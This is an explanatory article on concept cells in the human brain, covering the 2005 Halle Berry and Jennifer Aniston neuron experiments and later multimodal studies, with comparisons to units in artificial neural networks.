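# Concept cells in the human brain and multimodal concept units in artificial neural networks

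## Neurons in brains and in networks, and what it means to respond to a concept

A concept cell is a neuron that responds selectively to one person, place or object across different pictures and, in the stricter use of the term, also to its name. Concept cells are found in the human medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain on which memory depends. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues reported a cell in one patient's hippocampus that fired to photographs of the actress Halle Berry and also to the letters of her name. A photograph of a face and a row of letters have no visual features in common, so the obvious explanation is that the cell responded to the person they both refer to.

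Researchers in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained networks) have also searched artificial neural networks that take in both pictures and text for units that respond to a person or thing in either form. But a "neuron" in these networks is a very different object from a neuron in the brain, and its response is a different kind of measurement.

### Recording a single neuron in a person

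Researchers cannot ethically put wires into a healthy person's brain to record its cells, so most of these recordings come from epilepsy wards. Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014, *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*), and for some of these patients surgeons can remove the tissue where the seizures start. When scans and scalp recordings don't clearly show where that tissue is, the surgical team implants depth electrodes, thin probes that reach into the suspect regions, and waits for seizures. The wait lasts from a few days to a couple of weeks, and the patient is awake and can look at pictures on a laptop during that time.

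*Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes the usual probe, a hollow rod 1.25 mm across with eight clinical contacts along its length. These contacts are too large to pick out one cell, but a bundle of micro-wires runs through the rod and sticks out a few millimetres beyond its end. Each wire is 40 micrometres thick, and there are eight for recording and one for reference. Clinicians choose the sites on clinical grounds alone, so scientists can record only from the regions covered by the search for the seizures, and which cells lie near a wire tip is a matter of chance.

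These recordings yield a modest number of units. In *Human neuron activity during an 83-minute movie*, Darcher, Gerken and colleagues (2026) recorded 2,286 units from 29 patients with about ten bundles of wires each, or roughly two units per wire that detected any. Denser probes called Neuropixels now exist for human use, but in *A clinically integrated, frameless human Neuropixels workflow*, Layard Horsfall, Toma and colleagues (2026) tried them in only six people, during surgery, and knew of earlier recordings from only a few American centres.

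What a micro-wire picks up needs some processing before anyone can speak of a neuron. A neuron at rest holds a voltage of about −70 millivolts across its membrane. When it fires, that voltage swings towards positive values and back in about a millisecond, and a wire in the fluid nearby registers a small, brief deflection, the spike. Several neurons usually lie within range of one wire, and their spikes arrive in a single signal. Rey, Pedreira and Quian Quiroga (2015), in *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques*, set out how software separates them. It keeps the frequencies between roughly 300 and 3,000 Hz and marks a spike wherever the signal crosses a threshold, typically three to five times the noise level. Estimating that noise level takes some care, since the spikes themselves inflate an ordinary standard deviation. A common remedy uses the median:

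noise level = median(|X|) / 0.6745

Here X is the filtered signal, and the constant makes the result equal the standard deviation of the noise if the noise is normally distributed. Spikes take up so little of the recording that they barely change the median.

The software then groups the spikes by shape, because a neuron's form and its distance from the wire give its spikes a characteristic waveform. A group that appears to come from one neuron is called a single unit. A group containing spikes from several neurons that the software cannot separate is called a multi-unit. One sign of a multi-unit is a pair of spikes less than 2.5 milliseconds apart, too close for one neuron to have produced both. "Recorded unit" means either kind.

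All this matters more for concept cells than for most neurons, because they are nearly silent most of the time. Rey, Ison and colleagues describe a single wire in the left hippocampus that picked up 17,439 spikes in 16 minutes. Taken together, the spikes showed no clear response to any picture. After sorting, one unit with about 1% of the spikes fired for the Taj Mahal, and another with 4% fired for Vladimir Putin. This is also why brain scanners miss such cells. A scanner measures large populations, and neighbouring neurons in this region typically respond to unrelated things, as Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) point out in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*.

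### Where the medial temporal lobe sits

Visual signals pass from the retina to the primary visual cortex, where a neuron may respond to an edge at one particular angle in one small part of the visual field. Further along the ventral visual pathway, neurons respond to more complex things. In the inferotemporal cortex, the last purely visual stage, some respond to faces. This area connects directly to the medial temporal lobe, which consists of the hippocampus, the amygdala, the entorhinal cortex, the parahippocampal cortex and some neighbouring tissue.

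Inferotemporal neurons in monkeys respond about 100 milliseconds after a picture appears, and the corresponding human areas respond at a similar time, but medial temporal neurons respond only after about 300 milliseconds. Rey, Fried and Quian Quiroga (2014) note in *Timing of Single-Neuron and Local Field Potential Responses* that this is much later than the direct connection would predict. It remains unclear what happens in the gap.

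Evidence from brain damage suggests that the region supports memory rather than sight. The patient known as H.M. had this tissue removed on both sides to treat his epilepsy, before anyone knew what it did. He lost the ability to form new memories but performed about as well as other people on tests of perception. A cell there that fires in response to Halle Berry is therefore unlikely to help a person see her.

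### What an artificial neuron computes

An artificial neuron is a calculation that multiplies each number in a list by a weight set during training, adds up the products and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. One simple nonlinear function, the ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A layer applies many neurons to the same list, and their activations form a new list with one number per neuron.

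In a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, the text first breaks up into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for it. (Networks that take images commonly turn patches of the image into lists of the same kind.) The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running list of numbers at each token's position, which every layer reads and adds to. A layer has two parts. Its attention block carries information from one position to another, and its feed-forward block works on each position separately. In slightly simplified notation, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give the feed-forward block as

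output = f(x · W_in) · W_out

where x is the residual stream at one position and f is the nonlinearity. Each neuron owns one column of W_in, the weights with which it reads the stream, and one row of W_out, the weights with which it writes to it.

Suppose the stream is three numbers wide and holds (2, −1, 3), and a neuron's reading weights are (0.5, 1, 1). The sum is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 3. It is positive, so a ReLU leaves it unchanged and the activation is 3. If the writing weights are (0, 1, −0.5), the neuron adds 3 × (0, 1, −0.5) = (0, 3, −1.5) to the stream, which becomes (2, 2, 1.5) before any other neuron contributes. If the stream had held (2, −3, 1), the sum would have been −1 and the activation 0, so the neuron would have added nothing.

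Many real models instead use gated feed-forward blocks, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two such sums, one of them passed through the nonlinearity. Unlike a spike count, this activation can be negative. Because all the blocks add to one stream, it is also hard to trace a model's later behaviour back to a single neuron, a difficulty that *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) points out.

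Experimenters can measure artificial neurons far more thoroughly than neurons in a patient's brain. They can record the exact activation of every artificial neuron for as many inputs as they like, and the same input gives the same activation on every run. A patient sees about a hundred pictures, about six times each, while the electrodes pick up a few dozen units. However, a neuron in a language model has a separate activation at every token, so testing whether it responds to a sentence requires a choice about how to combine them. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) takes the average, which is reasonable, though an average can hide a strong response to a single word.

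### Modality, selectivity and invariance

Modality is the form in which a concept is presented, such as a picture, a written word, speech or a smell. Pictures and written words count as different modalities here, even though both are visual. Selectivity describes how few of the tested stimuli activate a neuron. Invariance describes how similar the neuron's responses are to different presentations of the same concept.

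Selectivity and invariance are easy to confuse because concept cells have both. The spike counts below are from four invented neurons, each tested with the same four stimuli.

| What the neuron fires to | Photo of Halle Berry | Her written name | Photo of the Eiffel Tower | Its written name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph only | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Any photograph | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
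| Halle Berry in either form | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron that fires to one photograph is as selective as this test allows, but it is not invariant, because it does not fire to the person's name. The neuron that fires to everything is perfectly invariant, but its firing gives no information about which stimulus was shown. The neurons in the last two rows each respond to two of the four stimuli, so counting effective stimuli cannot distinguish them. Only comparing their responses across forms shows that one responds to a particular person and the other to a particular medium.

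Real neurons can also pass a weaker test of selectivity without passing a stricter one. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 units that responded to exactly one picture in the test set. Of these, 86 (27%) also responded to the matching written name, and the paper uses the term "concept cell" only for those 86. In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues used a looser criterion, counting a unit as invariant if it responded mainly to different pictures of one individual, landmark or object, even if it also responded to something else.

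The choice of definition matters because two photographs of the same woman look alike in some respects. Some researchers have recently proposed that certain medial temporal cells are "feature neurons", which respond to visual similarity between faces rather than to a person's identity. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study behind this proposal showed each stimulus only once, accepted responses just two standard deviations above baseline, and found responses to single identities at 438 milliseconds, too late for perception. Quian Quiroga is not a neutral judge, since he has defended concept cells since their discovery, but anyone can check these objections against the study's method. In any case, visual similarity between faces cannot explain why a cell responds to a string of letters.

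### One cell per concept, or a pattern over many

For half a century, two extreme answers have framed the discussion of how a brain or a network could represent a person such as Halle Berry. In one, a dedicated neuron represents her and nothing else. In the other, individual neurons mean little on their own, and she is represented by a pattern of activity across a large population of neurons that also take part in the patterns for other people.

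A neuron dedicated to a single concept has been called a "grandmother cell" since about 1969, when Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT a story reprinted in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002). In the story, a neurosurgeon named Akakhi Akakhievitch finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, however she appears. He destroys them in the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel. Portnoy still remembers the blintzes his mother cooked and understands what a mother is, but he cannot remember her. Akakhievitch then moves on to grandmothers, which is where the term comes from.

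Lettvin did not know that Jerzy Konorski, a Polish neurophysiologist, had seriously proposed the same idea in 1967. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found that neurons respond to more complex shapes at each successive stage of visual processing, and Konorski reasoned that the sequence might continue until single neurons, which he called "gnostic" neurons, represented whole faces, hands or places. He also drew on patients who could no longer recognise one kind of thing, such as faces, after damage to one part of the cortex. A few years later Gross and his colleagues found neurons in monkeys that fired selectively to faces and hands, although even the most selective face cells usually responded, more weakly, to a variety of faces.

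Both schemes are more reasonable than their opponents suggest. Lettvin's surgeon had to remove thousands of mother cells, so losing one or two would do no harm. The main argument for patterns is capacity. Ten neurons with one concept each can represent ten concepts, whereas ten neurons that are each on or off can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. The drawbacks are that nobody can identify a pattern from one neuron, and that two concepts active at once may look like a third. A sparse code is a compromise in which each item activates a small fraction of the neurons. If exactly two of the ten neurons are active at a time, they can form 45 patterns.

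These schemes predict different recordings from an electrode in the hippocampus. A fully distributed code should yield neurons that respond to many of the pictures, while a single neuron per concept would be almost impossible to find by chance. Rey, Ison and colleagues report that medial temporal units respond on average to only 1–3% of the pictures shown, which looks like a sparse code. Researchers still dispute whether any of these cells should be called "grandmother cells", Lettvin's term.

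Researchers studying artificial networks took up the same question early. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace it to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network can learn to spread its concepts over many units. Many artificial neurons do respond to several unrelated things. Researchers attribute this to networks storing more features than they have neurons. In an artificial network, though, Akakhievitch's operation is harmless and takes a line of code. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* sets the activations of only a chosen group of neurons to zero, to test whether the group affects the model's behavior. One could do the same with a group that seems to respond to Halle Berry, then ask the model who played Catwoman.

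## The 2005 experiment that found neurons selective for one person

Before designing the experiment, Quian Quiroga and colleagues had some odd, unpublished recordings. One unit responded only to three completely different pictures of Bill Clinton. Others responded only to the Beatles, to cartoons from *The Simpsons* or to the basketball player Michael Jordan. Three pictures are weak evidence because they may happen to share some visual detail, so the group set out to look for such units systematically.

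Better equipment and software made the search possible. In the group's earlier studies, experimenters set the threshold for detecting spikes at the start of a session, and a neuron that was silent then usually went unnoticed. In *Invariance of Single Cells in Human MTL*, the supplement to the 2005 paper, Quian Quiroga explains that the team now kept the continuous signal and sorted it afterwards, and could record from 64 electrodes instead of 16.

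According to Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025), Quian Quiroga first showed patients photographs of scientists such as Albert Einstein and Richard Feynman, but the patients couldn't identify them. He then tried more recognisable people, including Jennifer Aniston, a star of the sitcom *Friends*.

### Screening and testing

Eight patients took part. In an initial screening session, each saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some chosen after an interview about the patient's interests. The researchers analysed the recordings straight away and listed every picture that had made at least one unit respond.

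In a later testing session, the team showed three to eight different views of each person or thing on the list. If the list was too short, they added pictures that had missed the criterion, starting with those that had drawn the strongest responses. They also mixed in single pictures of unrelated things. A typical testing session had about 89 pictures, including several views each of 14 people or objects. Each picture appeared six times for one second, in random order, and the patient pressed a key to indicate whether it showed a human face. In 18 of the 21 testing sessions, the set also included written names. A session took about half an hour. The team tried to hold it soon after the screening because recording conditions on a ward can change within hours, and the electrodes may no longer pick up a neuron found that morning.

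Quian Quiroga (2013), in *Searching for the Jennifer Aniston Neuron*, explains why several views are needed, using the example of a neuron that responded to a photograph of the footballer Diego Maradona. The neuron might have been responding to Maradona himself, or to the green turf, the colours of the shirt or the ball. Photographs of him in other clothes, postures and places separate these possibilities. For the same reason, the 2005 team made the views of each person as different as possible.

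### What counted as a response

For each picture, the researchers counted a unit's spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and took the median over the six presentations. They compared this with the baseline, the spike count in the 700 milliseconds that ended 300 milliseconds before the picture appeared. A picture drew a response if

median count > baseline mean + 5 × baseline standard deviation, and median count ≥ 2

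The median limits the effect of an unusual burst of spikes in a single presentation. For the median of six counts to reach two, at least three of the six presentations must have produced two or more spikes.

Which half of the criterion matters depends on how much the unit fires at baseline. The unit that became famous for responding to Jennifer Aniston averaged 0.02 spikes in the baseline window, and its five-standard-deviation threshold was 0.82 spikes. A median of one spike would have exceeded that threshold, so the two-spike minimum was the stricter requirement. A unit that averages several spikes per baseline window meets the minimum even when it isn't responding, so the five-standard-deviation threshold is the one that matters.

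The researchers recorded 993 units in 21 testing sessions, including 343 single units and 650 multi-units. Because the wires stayed in place between sessions, some neurons may have been counted more than once. Of these units, 132 (13%) responded to at least one picture, and on average they responded to only 2.8% of the pictures in the session. Among these 132, the researchers classed 51 as invariant, by a test explained below, and found 8 that responded selectively to an individual or object and to its written name.

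| Region | Responsive units | Invariant | Also responded to the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 60 | 27 | 6 |
| Parahippocampal gyrus | 20 | 11 | 0 |
| Amygdala | 30 | 8 | 1 |
| Entorhinal cortex | 22 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 132 | 51 | 8 |

The figures in the last column are probably too low, because they cover units from all 21 sessions, three of which included no names. The regional differences are based on small numbers, and the paper draws no firm conclusion from them.

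Roughly a third of the responsive units fired a burst of about six spikes between 300 and 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Another third fired until the picture disappeared, and the rest kept firing for up to a second afterwards. Patients pressed the key only after the picture had gone, so finger movement cannot explain the firing.

### The ROC test of invariance

A unit can meet the response criterion by responding to one photograph of Aniston without being selective for her. To test whether a unit responded to her pictures in general, the researchers used the receiver operating characteristic (ROC), a standard way to measure how well a signal separates two groups.

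The patient with the Aniston unit saw 87 pictures, of which seven showed Aniston alone and 80 showed something else. Suppose someone who sees only the unit's spike count for each picture guesses "Aniston alone" whenever the count exceeds some threshold. The hit rate is the share of the seven Aniston pictures with counts above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of the other 80 with counts above it. Both rates are zero when the threshold is very high. Lowering it step by step raises one or both, and plotting the hit rate against the false positive rate at every step gives the ROC curve.

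For this unit, the hit rate reached 1 while the false positive rate was still 0, so the area under the curve was 1.00. If a unit responded no differently to pictures of Aniston than to other pictures, the two rates would rise together, and its curve would follow the diagonal, with an area of about 0.5.

The area also equals the probability that a randomly chosen Aniston picture drew more spikes than a randomly chosen other picture, with ties counted as half. There are 7 × 80 = 560 such pairs, and an area of 1.00 means that the Aniston picture drew more spikes in essentially all of them. If one Aniston picture had drawn fewer spikes than 40 of the other pictures, and the Aniston picture had drawn more in every other pair, the area would have been 520/560 = 0.93. That is close to the median of 0.94 for the 51 invariant units, whose lowest area was 0.76.

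The area depends only on which picture of a pair drew the stronger response, not on how much stronger it was. A unit that fired strongly to every picture, and slightly more to those of Aniston, could also reach 1.00. A unit that passed the invariance test for the basketball player Kobe Bryant had an area of 0.78 and, according to the supplement, also responded to other images. The claim that invariant units respond to little else therefore rests on the 2.8% figure.

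To test whether an area could have arisen by chance, the researchers drew 99 random sets of seven pictures from the same session and computed the area for each, as if those seven had been the target. The unit passed only if its real area was larger than all 99. If the Aniston pictures were no different from a random set, the real area would have a 1 in 100 chance of being the largest. About 1.3 of the 132 responsive units would therefore pass by chance, but 51 passed: 38 for people, 6 for landmarks, 5 for animals and 2 for foods.

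The true rate of false passes was probably a little above 1%. The researchers ran the test only for individuals or objects with at least one picture that had already drawn a response, which gives the real set an advantage over random ones, and some units had more than one such candidate. But even at 5%, chance would account for fewer than seven units. The advantage also would not help a near-silent unit that fires only to one photograph of Aniston. Its area would be (1 + 6 × 0.5)/7 = 0.57, and about eight of the 99 random sets would contain the same photograph and tie with it, so the unit would almost always fail. In two other analyses of the same data, 55 units passed with single presentations instead of medians, and 49 passed with analysis of variance.

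A more serious weakness is that seven photographs of one woman look more alike than a random set of pictures, so a neuron that responded to a particular hairstyle might pass the comparison with all 99 random sets. One unit in the supplement responded to both Aniston and another actress from *Friends*, whom Gosline (2005), in *Why your brain has a Jennifer Aniston cell*, identifies as Lisa Kudrow. Charles Connor, a neuroscientist quoted there, took this to mean that the patient linked the two actresses in memory. Arruda and Quian Quiroga agree, and add that the neuron did not respond to other members of the cast. But the supplement describes the second actress as similar-looking, and a resemblance would explain these facts equally well.

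A purely visual explanation is harder to defend for the better-known Aniston unit. In a commentary published with the paper, Connor pointed out that most of the features shared by pictures of Aniston, such as the arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth, also appear in pictures of Julia Roberts. A neuron tuned to those features should have responded to both women, but this one did not respond to Roberts.

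The unit also did not respond to photographs of Aniston with Brad Pitt, so calling it "a neuron for Jennifer Aniston" slightly overstates what it responded to. The researchers counted these photographs among the 80 other pictures, so the lack of response to them contributed to the unit's perfect score. If they had counted every picture of Aniston as a target, the score would have been lower. In the same session, a multi-unit on the other side of the brain responded to the couple but not significantly to Aniston alone. The paper offers no explanation for these results. Perhaps the patient thought of the couple as a separate thing, or looked mostly at Pitt.

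### The Halle Berry unit

A written name doesn't look like the person it refers to, so visual resemblance can't explain why a neuron responds to both the name and the person's picture. The best example is the Halle Berry unit, recorded in the right hippocampus of a different patient. Quian Quiroga reports that the unit responded to four photographs of Berry, three of her dressed as Catwoman, a caricature of her and her written name. It did not respond to five caricatures of other people, seven other names, or 78 pictures of other people, animals and landmarks. The area under its ROC curve was 0.99.

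Each group of negative results rules out a simpler explanation. If the neuron had responded to drawings in general, the other caricatures should have activated it, and if it had responded to text in general, the other names should have too. The Catwoman costume is visually distinctive and might have activated the neuron by itself, but Quian Quiroga and colleagues report that pictures of Catwoman without Berry had no effect.

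In those pictures a mask hid most of Berry's face. The film was recent, and the patient presumably knew who was playing the part. A neuron that responds to Berry under a mask, and not to the same character without her, depends on that knowledge. (A different unit did respond preferentially to Catwoman. It also responded to pictures of animals.)

The same wire picked up a second neuron, which responded preferentially to Mother Teresa and not at all to Berry. Without good spike sorting, the two neurons would have looked like one unit that responded to both women.

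### The Sydney Opera House and the wrong building

A multi-unit in the left hippocampus responded to photographs of the Sydney Opera House and to the words "Sydney Opera", but not to the words "Eiffel Tower". It also responded to photographs of another building, the Baha'i Temple. When the researchers asked, the patient identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera House. They therefore treated all the photographs as showing one landmark and obtained an area under the ROC curve of 0.97.

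This scoring is right if the unit represents what the patient recognises. The neuron receives only the rest of the brain's interpretation of the picture, and the patient identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera House. On this view, counting the response to the temple as an error would have made the unit look less invariant than it was.

The patient's mistake is weak evidence that the neurons responded to the idea of the building rather than its shape. The patient presumably confused the two buildings because they look alike, and a neuron that responded to their shape would also have fired to both. The response to the written name is better evidence against shape, but this was a multi-unit, a group of neurons recorded together. One neuron in the group could have responded to the curved white roofs and another to the words. A single unit in the supplement also responded to both buildings,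 in a patient who did not tell them apart, but the supplement mentions no test of that unit with the name.

A cleaner experiment would use the same picture each time and vary what the patient believes about it. Quian Quiroga (2019), in *Plugging in to Human Memory*, cites later studies of this kind, including some that showed pictures so briefly that patients only sometimes recognised them. He concludes that the cells' firing depends on what people believe they saw.

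### Why the paper does not claim one cell per concept

News coverage compared these neurons to grandmother cells, but the paper explicitly rejects that interpretation. The most direct reason it gives is that eight of the 51 invariant units were invariant to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object. (These are not the same eight units that responded to written names.) Six of the eight were multi-units, which might have mixed signals from two neurons with one preference each, but the other two were single units, so this explanation does not apply to them.

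The paper also points out that a half-hour session covers a tiny fraction of what a patient knows. A neuron that did not respond to any of 80 pictures might have responded to another one.

The paper's remaining argument is that the search would usually have failed if each neuron responded to only one thing. Suppose a patient knows 10,000 people, places and things, and each neuron responds to exactly one. Ninety-four pictures would then include the right one for fewer than one neuron in a hundred, and with about 47 units per session, most screening sessions would find no responsive units. The testing sessions averaged six. The comparison is rough, because the researchers improved their odds by choosing familiar people and selected testing pictures that had already produced responses. Still, it suggests that each neuron responds to several things, most of which were not among the pictures shown.

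The discovery also implies that many neurons respond to Aniston. Quian Quiroga told Quanta Magazine that he would have been very unlikely to find one if it were the only one. Later estimates of the number of such neurons build on this reasoning.

The paper claims that the code is sparse and explicit. "Explicit" here means that one could tell from a very small number of neurons whether a given person was in the picture, without reading out a pattern across a large population.

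### Short sessions and hand-picked pictures

Each picture in the testing session was chosen because it, or another view of the same person or thing, had made a unit respond that morning. The test of invariance was still not circular, because it counted only spikes from new presentations and most of the views were new. A unit that had crossed the threshold by chance in the morning would also have been unlikely to cross it again for seven different photographs.

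The 13% of units that responded does not show how common such neurons are, because the pictures were partly chosen to make them respond. The figure could also be too low, since a silent unit may have responded to a picture that wasn't in the set. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, published two decades later, gives the same caution about its unresponsive units. The evidence for the selectivity of the responsive units is stronger. In the screening sessions, before any selection, they responded to 3.1% of the pictures, which is not significantly different from the 2.8% in testing. *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain* reports 2.6% in later screening sessions with about 105 pictures, where the typical responsive neuron fired to two of them.

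Showing the pictures repeatedly could have created some of the responses the experiment was meant to find. In the supplement, the single unit that responded to the two buildings also responded to Aniston with Pitt, who have no obvious connection to either building. Connor suggested that the patient might have formed a new association because the researchers had repeatedly shown these pictures close together. Such an effect seems unlikely to explain typical responses. Quian Quiroga notes that these neurons respond the first time a patient sees a picture in an experiment, so they must already have been tuned to its subject.

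Valdez, Papesh and colleagues (2015) raised the possibility that repetition could also make neurons look more selective than they are in *Distributed representation of visual objects by single neurons in the human brain*. They recorded 432 neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala during a single, more natural viewing session. On average, the neurons encoded 26% of the objects, nearly ten times the figure from 2005, and more neurons encoded several objects than encoded only one.

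Even if a neuron responds to a picture the first time it is shown, its weaker responses may fade as the pictures are repeated. Rey and colleagues found that responses shrink over roughly the first 15 presentations before they level off above baseline, so a response that starts near the threshold could drop below it. But if fading were the main explanation for the gap between the two studies, neurons should have been clearly more selective in the testing sessions, when patients had already seen some of the pictures six times, than in the screening sessions. The difference between 3.1% and 2.8% is far too small for that. Other differences between the studies, such as the objects shown and the rule for deciding that a neuron encodes an object, probably account for more of the gap.

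## The same cell tested with pictures, written names, spoken names and smells

The words "Halle Berry" on a laptop screen are a visual stimulus, just as her photograph is, so the neuron that responds to both could have a visual explanation. Film posters and magazine covers print actors' names beside their faces, and the neuron may have learned to respond to two sights that often appear together.

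Speech is a stronger test because it enters through the ear, and the brain first processes sound in a different place from sight. Neurons in the superior temporal gyrus, near the auditory cortex, can respond to speech but barely fire while a person reads. Some neurons in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the temporal lobe, respond to reading but barely fire to speech. A cell that fires to the photograph, the written name and the spoken name must therefore receive information from both the eye and the ear.

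Even a neuron that responds to a famous person's spoken name could be purely visual, because the listener may picture the face and the neuron could respond to that mental picture.

### Oprah Winfrey and Saddam Hussein

Quian Quiroga, Kraskov and colleagues (2009), in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*, added spoken names to the 2005 design. They recorded more than 750 neurons in seven patients, according to National Geographic's *Your brain on Oprah and Saddam*, and presented each person or object as three different pictures, a printed name and a name spoken by a computer. With a synthetic voice, patients could identify Oprah Winfrey only from the words, not from the familiar sound of her own voice.

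*An extension of the localist representation theory* (Roy, 2013) quotes the paper's description of two units. One, in the left anterior hippocampus, fired to all three pictures of Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. It also fired more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg, but to nothing else in the set. The other, in the entorhinal cortex, fired to pictures of Saddam Hussein and to his written and spoken name, and did not respond to any other picture, text or sound.

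National Geographic reports that the Winfrey neuron became a thousand times more active when her face or name appeared. A ratio like that mostly reflects how rarely the neuron fires at rest. A neuron that fires once every 50 seconds at rest and 20 times a second during a response has increased its rate a thousandfold. One that goes from 4 spikes a second to 14 adds about half as many spikes, but its rate increases only 3.5 times.

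Other units in the study responded to more than one thing. One responded to Yoda and Luke Skywalker, another to snakes and spiders, and a third to the Sydney Opera House, the World Trade Center, the White House and the Baha'i Temple. A neuron can therefore respond across modalities without being tuned to a single concept.

Brain scans had already suggested that some regions combine information from different senses. But a scan cannot show whether the same neurons respond to both a face and a spoken name, or whether two intermingled groups of neurons each respond to only one. The Winfrey and Hussein units show that a single neuron can respond to both.

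Quian Quiroga, Kraskov and colleagues also found that multimodal invariance increases along the hierarchy within the medial temporal lobe. The parahippocampal cortex, at the lower end, receives much of its input from visual areas and projects to the entorhinal cortex, which projects to the hippocampus. The 2005 counts suggested the same order: none of 20 responsive parahippocampal units also responded to a name, compared with 6 of 60 in the hippocampus. Those counts are weak evidence on their own, because if the true rate were 10% in both regions, a sample of 20 would contain no such unit about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

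The parahippocampal cells may also have had fewer chances to show multimodal responses. Arruda and Quian Quiroga note that these neurons respond to scenes rather than to people or objects, and more strongly to outdoor scenes than to indoor ones. A scene neuron would not be expected to fire to the name "Oprah Winfrey", so a test that relies mainly on people's names will make this region look less multimodal than it might be.

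### Five stimuli, thirty times each

In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) presented each stimulus 30 times, because six presentations can show that a cell responds to a picture but are too few to show whether it responds differently to two pictures of the same person. They recorded neurons in six patients in Buenos Aires over 16 sessions. After a screening session with about 100 pictures, they chose three to five that had made a neuron fire and built a set of five stimuli around each: the original picture, two new pictures of the same person, the written name and the name spoken by a synthetic voice. A session with four people therefore had 20 stimuli and 600 trials.

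Of 450 units in these follow-up sessions, 35 responded to at least one stimulus, 19 of them in the hippocampus and 16 in the amygdala. One hippocampal unit fired at 3.65 spikes a second at baseline and at 14.19 for the five stimuli associated with the actor Jackie Chan. It did not respond to another actor, Luciano Castro. Seven of the 35 units responded to more than one person, which gave 47 unit-person pairs. The researchers reported invariance as a percentage of these pairs, not of units.

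The test for visual invariance compared a unit's spike counts for the three pictures of a person with its counts for three randomly chosen pictures, one from each of three other identities in the session. It repeated the comparison 1,000 times with new random choices, and a pairing of a unit with a person passed if the median p-value was below 0.01. Of the 47 pairings, 36 (77%) passed. The written name drew a response in 38% of pairings and the spoken name in 45%, and 28% passed all three tests.

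These cells responded to spoken names at least as often as to written ones, although speech may be the stronger test in principle. More pairings also passed all three tests than chance would predict. If the tests were independent, about 13% would have passed all three (0.77 × 0.38 × 0.45), less than half the observed share. At least 13 of the roughly 18 pairings with a response to the written name also had a response to the spoken one. A shared representation of the person, which both names activate, would explain this overlap. A more mundane possibility is that some neurons respond so strongly to their preferred person that even their weaker responses pass the threshold.

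Similar shares of pairings passed the picture test in the hippocampus and the amygdala. Responses to names were more common in the hippocampus, and a significantly higher share of its pairings passed all three tests, though each region had fewer than 20 responsive units.

### Whether the firing distinguishes two pictures of one person

A unit can pass the invariance test without responding equally to the three pictures. It might fire 12 spikes to a publicity photograph, 8 to a profile and 5 to a blurred snapshot, and still fire more to all of them than to anyone else. This is called a graded code, and it is typical of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex. Their response falls off gradually as a face or an object turns, so the spike count carries information about the view as well as about the face or object itself.

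Rey and colleagues looked for such differences with a permutation test. Suppose a unit's median count is 8 spikes over 30 presentations of one picture and 6 over 30 presentations of another, a difference of 2. The test randomly reassigns the picture labels among the 60 trials and recalculates the difference. If hundreds of 1,000 shuffles produce a difference of 2 or more, the real difference could easily be due to chance. If only three do, the unit probably responds differently to the two pictures. The same procedure works for latency, the delay between the stimulus and the start of the response.

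The percentages below cover only pairs in which the unit responded to both stimuli.

| Pair of stimuli for the same person | Significant difference in strength | Significant difference in latency |
|---|---|---|
| Two pictures | 20% | 8% |
| A picture and the written name | 35% | 44% |
| A picture and the spoken name | 37% | 55% |

Failing to find a difference does not prove that two responses are the same, because 30 trials might be too few to reveal a small one. But in the rows for names, the test found differences between pictures and names far more often with the same number of trials, especially in latency, so it was not too weak to find any.

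The researchers also trained a decoder, a program that uses the spike count from a single trial to predict which stimulus the patient saw. For a hippocampal unit that responded to three pictures of the Argentine celebrity Charlotte Caniggia, the decoder identified the right picture 30% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. It could tell individual stimuli apart at better than chance for only 7 of the 35 units. But it could distinguish people who activated a unit from people who did not for 33 of the 35, even though the researchers trained it on one stimulus of each kind and tested it on different ones.

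Rey and colleagues call this a "nearly binary" code because each unit fired close to its own maximum for most of the stimuli that activated it and close to baseline for everything else. The maximum varied widely between units, so "binary" does not mean that all active neurons fire at the same rate.

The evidence for the two levels is good but somewhat weaker than it looks in the graphs. When a unit fired below its baseline for some stimulus, the researchers set its strength to zero. Ordinary fluctuation takes a neuron below baseline about half the time, so part of the pile-up at zero comes from this rule. They also replaced each spike count with "high" or "low" and ran the decoder again, and it could tell the stimuli apart for 8 units instead of 7. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because the decoder had failed for most units even with the full counts. Repeating the simplification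 on the decoder that separated people would have been more informative, because that decoder had performed well enough for a drop to show.

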